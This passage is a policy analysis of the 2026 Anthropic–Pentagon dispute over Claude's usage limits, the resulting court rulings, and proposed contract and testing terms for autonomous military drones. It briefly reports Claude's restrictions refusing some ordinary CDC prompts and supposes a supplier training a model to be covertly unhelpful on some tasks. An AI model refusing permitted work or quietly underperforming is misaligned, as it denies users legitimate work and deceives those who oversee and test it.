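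Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", a problem that gets worse as models improve. For example, if officials may lawfully buy location records for millions of people, that permission matters more once AI can read them all.

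The limit on autonomous warfare was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which lets a weapon choose its targets if senior officials approve it.

### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

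Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

A military operation worsened the dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Lin's order records that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use, and that Michael identified nothing Anthropic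 had done to stop it.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

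Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

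### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Similar acts, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
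| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's speech didn't cause the exclusion |
| Result | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk that the 2018 act covers. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A supplier with good intentions can do both, and Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic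 does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant hostile acts carried out by deception. On her reading, the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a narrower threat. The majority's reading is awkward because many ordinary software licences forbid some uses and so "deny" a function in this sense.

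The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the two statutes can't explain why. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes. The Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

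Lin read the same events differently. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The timing doesn't show which judge is right, because Amodei rejected the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. Michael gave both as reasons in his memo, writing that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it used the negotiations for publicity. When motives are mixed, the outcome can depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to show that it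 would have done the same without the speech.

Both rulings were in force in late 2026. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive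 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three reversals are weak evidence for that forecast without a count of the similar rulings that the court left alone.

### Is a supplier that can change its model a risk?

The government's security argument starts from the fact that even the makers of an AI model can't fully predict what it will do. Michael warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and he feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

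The fear of sudden sabotage found little support in the California court. According to Lin's order, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company must train a new version, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government backed away from its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

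The appeals court accepted a more careful form of the argument. It reasoned that the Pentagon will want new versions of Claude, since the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. The D.C. Circuit majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In the best-documented case, a mild one from 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

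The concern about future versions is reasonable, because a test could easily miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train their own models. Anthropic differed by telling its customer which uses it objected to. Those objections are some evidence of how it might train a later model, but not that it would hide the change. A supplier planning to hide such a change would have had little reason to announce its objections.

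### Who should decide?

Hegseth's broader argument was that decisions about military operations belong to the president and the American people rather than "unelected tech executives", and he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. This argument deserves more weight than his insults, because if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer who relied on software from ten companies would have to obey ten lists that Congress didn't write.

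Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would need to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. No commander could sensibly run an operation that way. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its two limits.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and presented the limits as advice about its own product. Amodei wrote in January that they came from knowing the models' "edge cases, and failure modes". The maker probably knows more than the buyer about where a model fails, and an "any lawful use" clause gives that knowledge no weight. An absolute ban relies on it entirely, although the buyer knows more about the battlefield.

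The company also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the hearing in May, the company's lawyer said the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked.

The Pentagon couldn't have solved its whole problem by not buying Claude, because contractors had built Claude into their own products. The appeals court accepted that examining every contractor's use would be slow and expensive, and let Hegseth make a "clean break". That is a fair reason to take Claude out of military systems. But Hegseth's announcement also implied that a firm that sells the Army trucks couldn't use Claude for its payroll, and the difficulty of checking contractors doesn't explain that.

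The democratic argument would also be stronger if elected officials had made more of the decisions. Congress hasn't finished its draft rules, and the Pentagon's lawyers judge what is lawful in most cases. So in practice, "any lawful use" moves the decision from a company to the department that wants to use the product.

### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. His January order covered every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand.

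OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the news site The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. Neither his memo nor Hegseth's remark shows what any of the three companies signed.

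The wording of such a deal determines whether it adds anything to existing law. An "any lawful use" clause adds nothing by itself, since the military may already do whatever is lawful. A promise to keep humans in control wherever Pentagon policy requires it adds almost nothing, because the Pentagon can change the policy. The promise would add something if it held the Pentagon to the 2023 directive even if that directive were later changed. A safety layer could add more still if the company runs it and can block requests.

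A filter that blocks requests would interfere with the military more than Anthropic's limits did, because those limits existed only in a contract. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, such a filter also "denies" a function. The difference is that the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's terms. A supplier's safeguards therefore depend on the Pentagon's continued approval, and the Pentagon can threaten a designation if it changes its mind.

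### What the next supplier learns

Henderson described the choice facing whoever replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The sums involved strongly favor agreeing. Anthropic stood to lose at most $200 million over two years by walking away from its 2025 agreement, but it estimated that the full set of penalties could have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high figure, and Lin's ruling removed the widest penalty. Still, even half a billion dollars would be a large loss to accept in order to keep two clauses in a contract.

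Most of that loss would come from other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude for a small part of its business may find it simpler to stop using it than to work out which uses are still allowed.

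Suppliers may also learn to keep quiet. Michael counted an executive's question about an operation as evidence against Anthropic, so the next company may decide not to ask how the military is using its model. Asking is one of the few ways a supplier can discover that a customer is relying on a model for something it does badly. And because the appeals court treated motive as irrelevant, a company gains no legal advantage by stating its limits openly. To avoid a fight, it could sign the "any lawful use" clause and train its model to be unhelpful with certain tasks, which would be much closer to the hidden manipulation the Pentagon says it fears.

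Other AI companies have mixed interests because each can win the business that Anthropic lost but could also be the next to receive a demand. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and so did technology trade associations, but this support did not require their companies to turn down a contract.

Anthropic kept some bargaining power because its products were good. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin took this as a sign that the government didn't really consider Anthropic a saboteur. But the government could use Mythos to find software flaws without crossing either of the disputed limits, so its interest in the model did little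 to help Anthropic defend them.

In most of the cases so far, companies pressed the military to buy, but here the military pushed to remove a limit on autonomy, and competition among suppliers made that pressure effective. If four companies offer similar models and three accept any lawful use, the fourth controls only whether its own model is used. Its refusal may still delay a project or leave the military with a worse model for the job, which could make the weapon more dangerous. All four could keep the limit in place by refusing together, but competitors who agree not to sell something risk an antitrust case. Congress could impose the same limit on all of them without that risk.

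## What contract terms would make safety requirements hold?

Anthropic tried to use a contract to limit what the military did with its product. The military can also use a contract to make a supplier prove that a weapon is safe enough before the supplier gets paid. Suppose the brigade that keeps losing drones to jamming wants one that identifies and attacks enemy vehicles without a live link. This drone picks its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the contract must set one.

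### From "reliable" to a number

A programme office in a hurry might require "reliable target identification", which is too vague for any drone to clearly fail. If a drone attacks a tractor, the supplier can argue that it is still reliable because it ignored all the other tractors.

The Army's augmented-reality headset had a similar problem. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials hadn't defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in combat.

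Goussac and Boulanin want militaries to write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids, because safety measures are hard to add later. For the brigade's drone, such a requirement might read:

> With its control link off, the drone must attack fewer than 1% of the vehicles it meets that are not on the target list, and more than 70% of those that are, each at 95% confidence. To pass, it may attack at most one of 473 vehicles off the list and must attack at least 78 of 100 on it. Government testers will choose the vehicles and sites and keep them secret from the supplier. At least a quarter of each set of trials will take place in snow or heavy rain, a quarter at night, and a quarter with smoke or camouflage. If the drone fails, the Army owes nothing for production drones and may buy elsewhere. The supplier may retake the whole test once, after changing the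 software.

The clause needs both percentages because a drone that never attacks anything would make no wrong attacks. It also has to specify what the error rate is a percentage of. At 1% per vehicle, a drone that passes 50 civilian vehicles while searching for a tank would have about a 40% chance of attacking at least one of them. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%.

Officials may dislike seeing such a number in writing, since it looks like permission to attack one civilian vehicle in every hundred. But a vague clause doesn't make the drone more accurate, and it leaves no agreed limit on mistakes.

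### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a drone's true error rate is exactly 1%, so it has a 0.99 chance of handling each vehicle correctly. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ. The Army wants a drone this bad, or worse, to pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the Army needs 299 trials. Here, 95% confidence means that a drone that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing all 299 trials without a failure. It doesn't mean that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement.

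If the Army allows one error, it must add the chance of making exactly one mistake, which is n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The total falls below 5% at 473 trials. Suppose each trial costs $5,000 for the range, the crew, the vehicles and the jammers:

| Error rate to rule out | Errors allowed | Trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 | $1.5 million |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | $2.4 million |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | $15 million |

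An order of 900 drones at $10,000 each costs $9 million. Ruling out a 1% error rate would add between a sixth and a quarter to that cost, and ruling out a 0.1% rate would cost more than the drones themselves.

The supplier also has to worry that a good drone can fail by chance. A drone with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the clause allows, would pass the 299-trial test only 74% of the time. It would pass the 473-trial test 92% of the time, so the longer test may be worth the extra $900,000 or so.

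Buyer and seller both gain from a looser safety clause. Raising the permitted error rate from 1% to 5% cuts the number of error-free trials required from 299 to 59, so the programme office saves money and gets its drones sooner, and the supplier is more likely to pass. Soldiers and civilians near the target would bear the risk, but they aren't in the negotiation.

It is even easier to keep the numbers and make the tests less demanding. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions, but only 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers were correct 84% of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system detected missile threats correctly only 25% of the time because testers gave it footage from an unfamiliar angle. Newer software may do much better, but testing it in clear weather still doesn't show how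 well it works in snow.

Suppose only 10 of the 299 trials take place in snow, and the drone makes no errors in other conditions but attacks the wrong vehicle in 5% of snowy trials. It would still have a 60% chance of passing. Even the brigade's clause only limits the average error rate across its mix of conditions. To show that the rate is below 1% in snow, the Army would need at least 299 trials there.

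The trials must also differ from one another, because flying past the same parked tractor 299 times mostly tests whether the drone can recognise that tractor. The clause limits retakes because a drone at the 1% limit has up to a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and so up to about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

### Who runs the trials, and what they can see

Independent testing is the obvious safeguard when suppliers have an interest in passing. But independent testers cost money and compete for time on test ranges, and the Pentagon's operational testing office has lost half its staff. Some industry leaders want the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this with the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to let Boeing oversee some of its own safety work, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes.

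Even an outside company hired to test a system may have a financial interest in the result, so the contract should bar testers that do. The Pentagon, for example, has relied on Scale AI to develop a framework for testing military uses of large language models, although Scale also supplies it with such models.

Federal law keeps a contractor's employees out of most operational testing of its own major weapons, but a $9 million drone order is far too small for this rule to apply. Britain takes another approach with its AI Model Arena, which Goussac and Boulanin describe as a standard platform for comparing AI models against defence benchmarks. They also note that the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring.

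Testers also need logs that record what the drone detected and why it attacked. Without them, they can't tell whether the software misidentified a tractor as a tank or followed the wrong vehicle. Logs are easy to store during trials but harder to recover from combat, because a drone that attacks without a communications link usually destroys them.

Suppliers object most to sharing training data and software details, which could help a competitor if they leaked. The Army could reduce that risk by inspecting this material on the supplier's premises and using it only for testing and accident investigations. Toh and Ayoub think the Pentagon already has the legal authority to negotiate this kind of access.

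Access also helps with security. In September 2025 an Army memo reported "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The memo attributed them to the system's "black box" nature, which kept the Army from controlling what users could see and do. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately.

### Testing the update as well as the drone

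A passing result applies only to the software version that was tested. If the supplier changes the software every two weeks and the Army repeats all 473 trials each time, the Army will have to run more than 12,000 trials a year. No programme office would pay for that, and soldiers might wait months for an update to counter a new jammer.

A workable clause would set the amount of testing according to what an update changes. The supplier would run every update against a large library of recorded flights, which the Army keeps secret so that nobody can train the software on it. A change to navigation might also need a few dozen test flights. A new target-recognition model, or a move from farmland to cities, would require the full test. Until an update passed, soldiers would keep using the last approved version.

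Suppliers will object that the Army could misclassify a harmless change and delay a useful one. American medical device law offers a partial answer. Since 2022, it has let regulators approve a plan for future changes in advance, so a manufacturer needs a new review only for changes outside the plan. The Army could agree on a similar plan with a supplier before signing the contract, while it can still choose another.

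### When the Army pays and when it can order more

A supplier has a stronger reason to fix a fault when its production bill goes unpaid than when it receives a critical report. But withholding payment is hard on a small company that has already bought parts and hired workers. Lockheed Martin can wait six months for its money much more easily than a start-up can, so a strict payment clause could push new entrants out. The Army can avoid much of this harm by paying for prototypes and trials whatever the result, and making only the production payment depend on passing.

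Standard federal contracts have long allowed something similar, called first article testing. The government tests an early unit before it approves the rest of the order, and a supplier that starts production before approval does so at its own risk.

A prototype agreement needs this protection more, because a successful prototype can lead to a production order without another competition. "Success" should mean passing the agreed test, or the programme office can declare success after a good demonstration. The Army could still order 50 drones early, so that soldiers can learn to use them and find faults, and order the other 850 only after the drone passes the test.

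The company will say its production line can't stand idle. Commanders may agree if they are losing soldiers while testers wait for snow, and members of Congress may agree if the factory is in their district. These objections can be reasonable, but they can also turn a test into a formality.

A strict clause does little if officials can quietly relax it later, and the research on federal contracts found that politically connected firms tend to bid low and then renegotiate. The contract could require someone outside the programme office to approve any change to the test and record the reason. In an emergency, that person could still let the Army field the drone, but everyone would know it hadn't passed the test.

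### Who pays when the drone gets it wrong?

According to Toh and Ayoub, Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify who is accountable when an autonomous weapon causes harm that violates the laws of war. A contract can settle who pays for a faulty product, though not whether a commander is criminally responsible. Goussac and Boulanin also see the contract as the place to assign responsibility for particular risks and failures.

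The supplier could easily promise to replace faulty drones, but making it pay for every wrongful death would be much harder. Insurers might refuse to cover unpredictable combat losses, and a small firm could go bankrupt before it compensated anyone. The supplier could also reasonably object that it doesn't choose where the Army sends the drone.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded makers of military equipment from certain claims over defective designs. This protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that the maker knew about and the government didn't. A detailed test clause could therefore help a supplier in court if its drone passed the test.

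It therefore makes sense to tie the supplier's liability to what it controls. The supplier should pay if it hid a known fault, delivered software that differed from the tested version, or failed to report a dangerous error. The Army should bear the risk if it used the drone in conditions the test didn't cover.

Broad guarantees have a poor record. Congress began requiring them from makers of major weapons in 1984 but repealed the requirement in 1997, after government auditors found that the guarantees cost far more than they returned.

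### Keeping the ability to leave

All these terms weaken if the Army can't replace the supplier. Early in the F-35 programme, the Pentagon left maintenance to Lockheed Martin. Toh and Ayoub write that this has made it difficult to oversee repairs and control costs.

For the brigade's drone, the Army would need documented connections between the aircraft, its software and the control station, so that another company could replace one part without rebuilding the rest. It would also need the right to keep using the last approved version and help from the supplier during a handover. A right to cancel isn't enough if using it would immediately leave soldiers without working drones.

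The Army would pay more for these rights at the start. A venture-backed supplier has a strong reason to resist granting them, since its valuation depends on future sales. Federal law already requires major weapons programmes to use replaceable modules where practicable, but small drone orders again fall outside the rule. The Army could make its threat to leave a supplier most convincing by keeping a second one under contract, although it would have to train soldiers on two products.

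Bowne found that commercial AI firms generally prefer flexible contracts to fixed requirements. The brigade's clause leaves them a good deal of freedom because it specifies what the drone must achieve but not how the software works.

### What SIPRI and the Brennan Center propose

In their study for SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states build their legal duties and commitments on responsible AI into procurement, especially when they write requirements and contracts. They also recommend that each state publish what it expects from suppliers, including "acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols". Finally, they want procurement to become part of international talks on military AI, so that states can learn from each other and develop a common vocabulary.

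Publishing the expectations would protect the brigade's clause more than any other measure. A programme manager under pressure would have to justify giving this drone an easier test than the last one, and every bidder could include the same trials in its price. The Army would have to keep some details secret, because an enemy who knew exactly which camouflage the testers used could choose another kind. Goussac and Boulanin accept that much of the work has yet to be done, partly because questioning a supplier takes technical expertise.

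In their proposals for the Brennan Center, Toh and Ayoub deal more with the institutions around a contract. They recommend expanding the Pentagon's operational testing office instead of cutting it, and having it keep publishing yearly unclassified reports. They would allow waivers of the senior review for autonomous weapons only in genuine emergencies and for a limited time. They also want Congress to consider extending the review to some semi-autonomous weapons, and to identify weapons that should be prohibited because they leave too little room for human judgement.

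On price, they would lower the threshold for certified cost data from $10 million to $750,000 and narrow the definition of a commercial product. The $9 million drone order would then need certified data unless another exemption applied. The data would help the Army judge whether the supplier's price for extra testing was fair. These changes would also bring back paperwork that keeps some new firms away, so the case for them is strongest where the Army has only one realistic supplier.

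Toh and Ayoub proposed that the White House strengthen its national security memorandum on AI, but the White House rescinded the memorandum three months after their report appeared.

### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 is already law, as Public Law 119-60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights the act's framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, its security requirements for buying AI systems, and its policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The advocacy group ARI reports that another section directs intelligence agencies to document the capabilities, limitations and data sources of their AI and to keep testing it. The brigade's testers would want much the same information, but that section doesn't cover Army drones.

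The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes further on weapons. It would require the operational testing office to ensure that autonomous systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association. This standard is better than a demonstration in easy conditions because it includes an enemy who responds. But it sets no error rate or confidence level, so a contract would still need to specify both. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

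Other parts of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) deal with contract terms. They would change the rules on technical data rights, require reporting on other transaction agreements, and revise an alternative testing route for designated programmes. The bill would also expand the authority to reverse-engineer prototypes, which could matter to a buyer that failed to negotiate for the design.

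The House bill updates the policy on autonomous systems and includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The bill also has a section on a test repository and regional test hubs, according to the legislative site Bill Sponsor. Shared hubs might reduce the cost of trials, since several programmes could use the same vehicles, jammers and crews.

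Neither bill had become law by early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to take up its own bill despite a 50–46 majority in favor, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The main dispute was over the war with Iran, not the testing of autonomous weapons. If the two chambers don't agree before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and the committees will have to start again.
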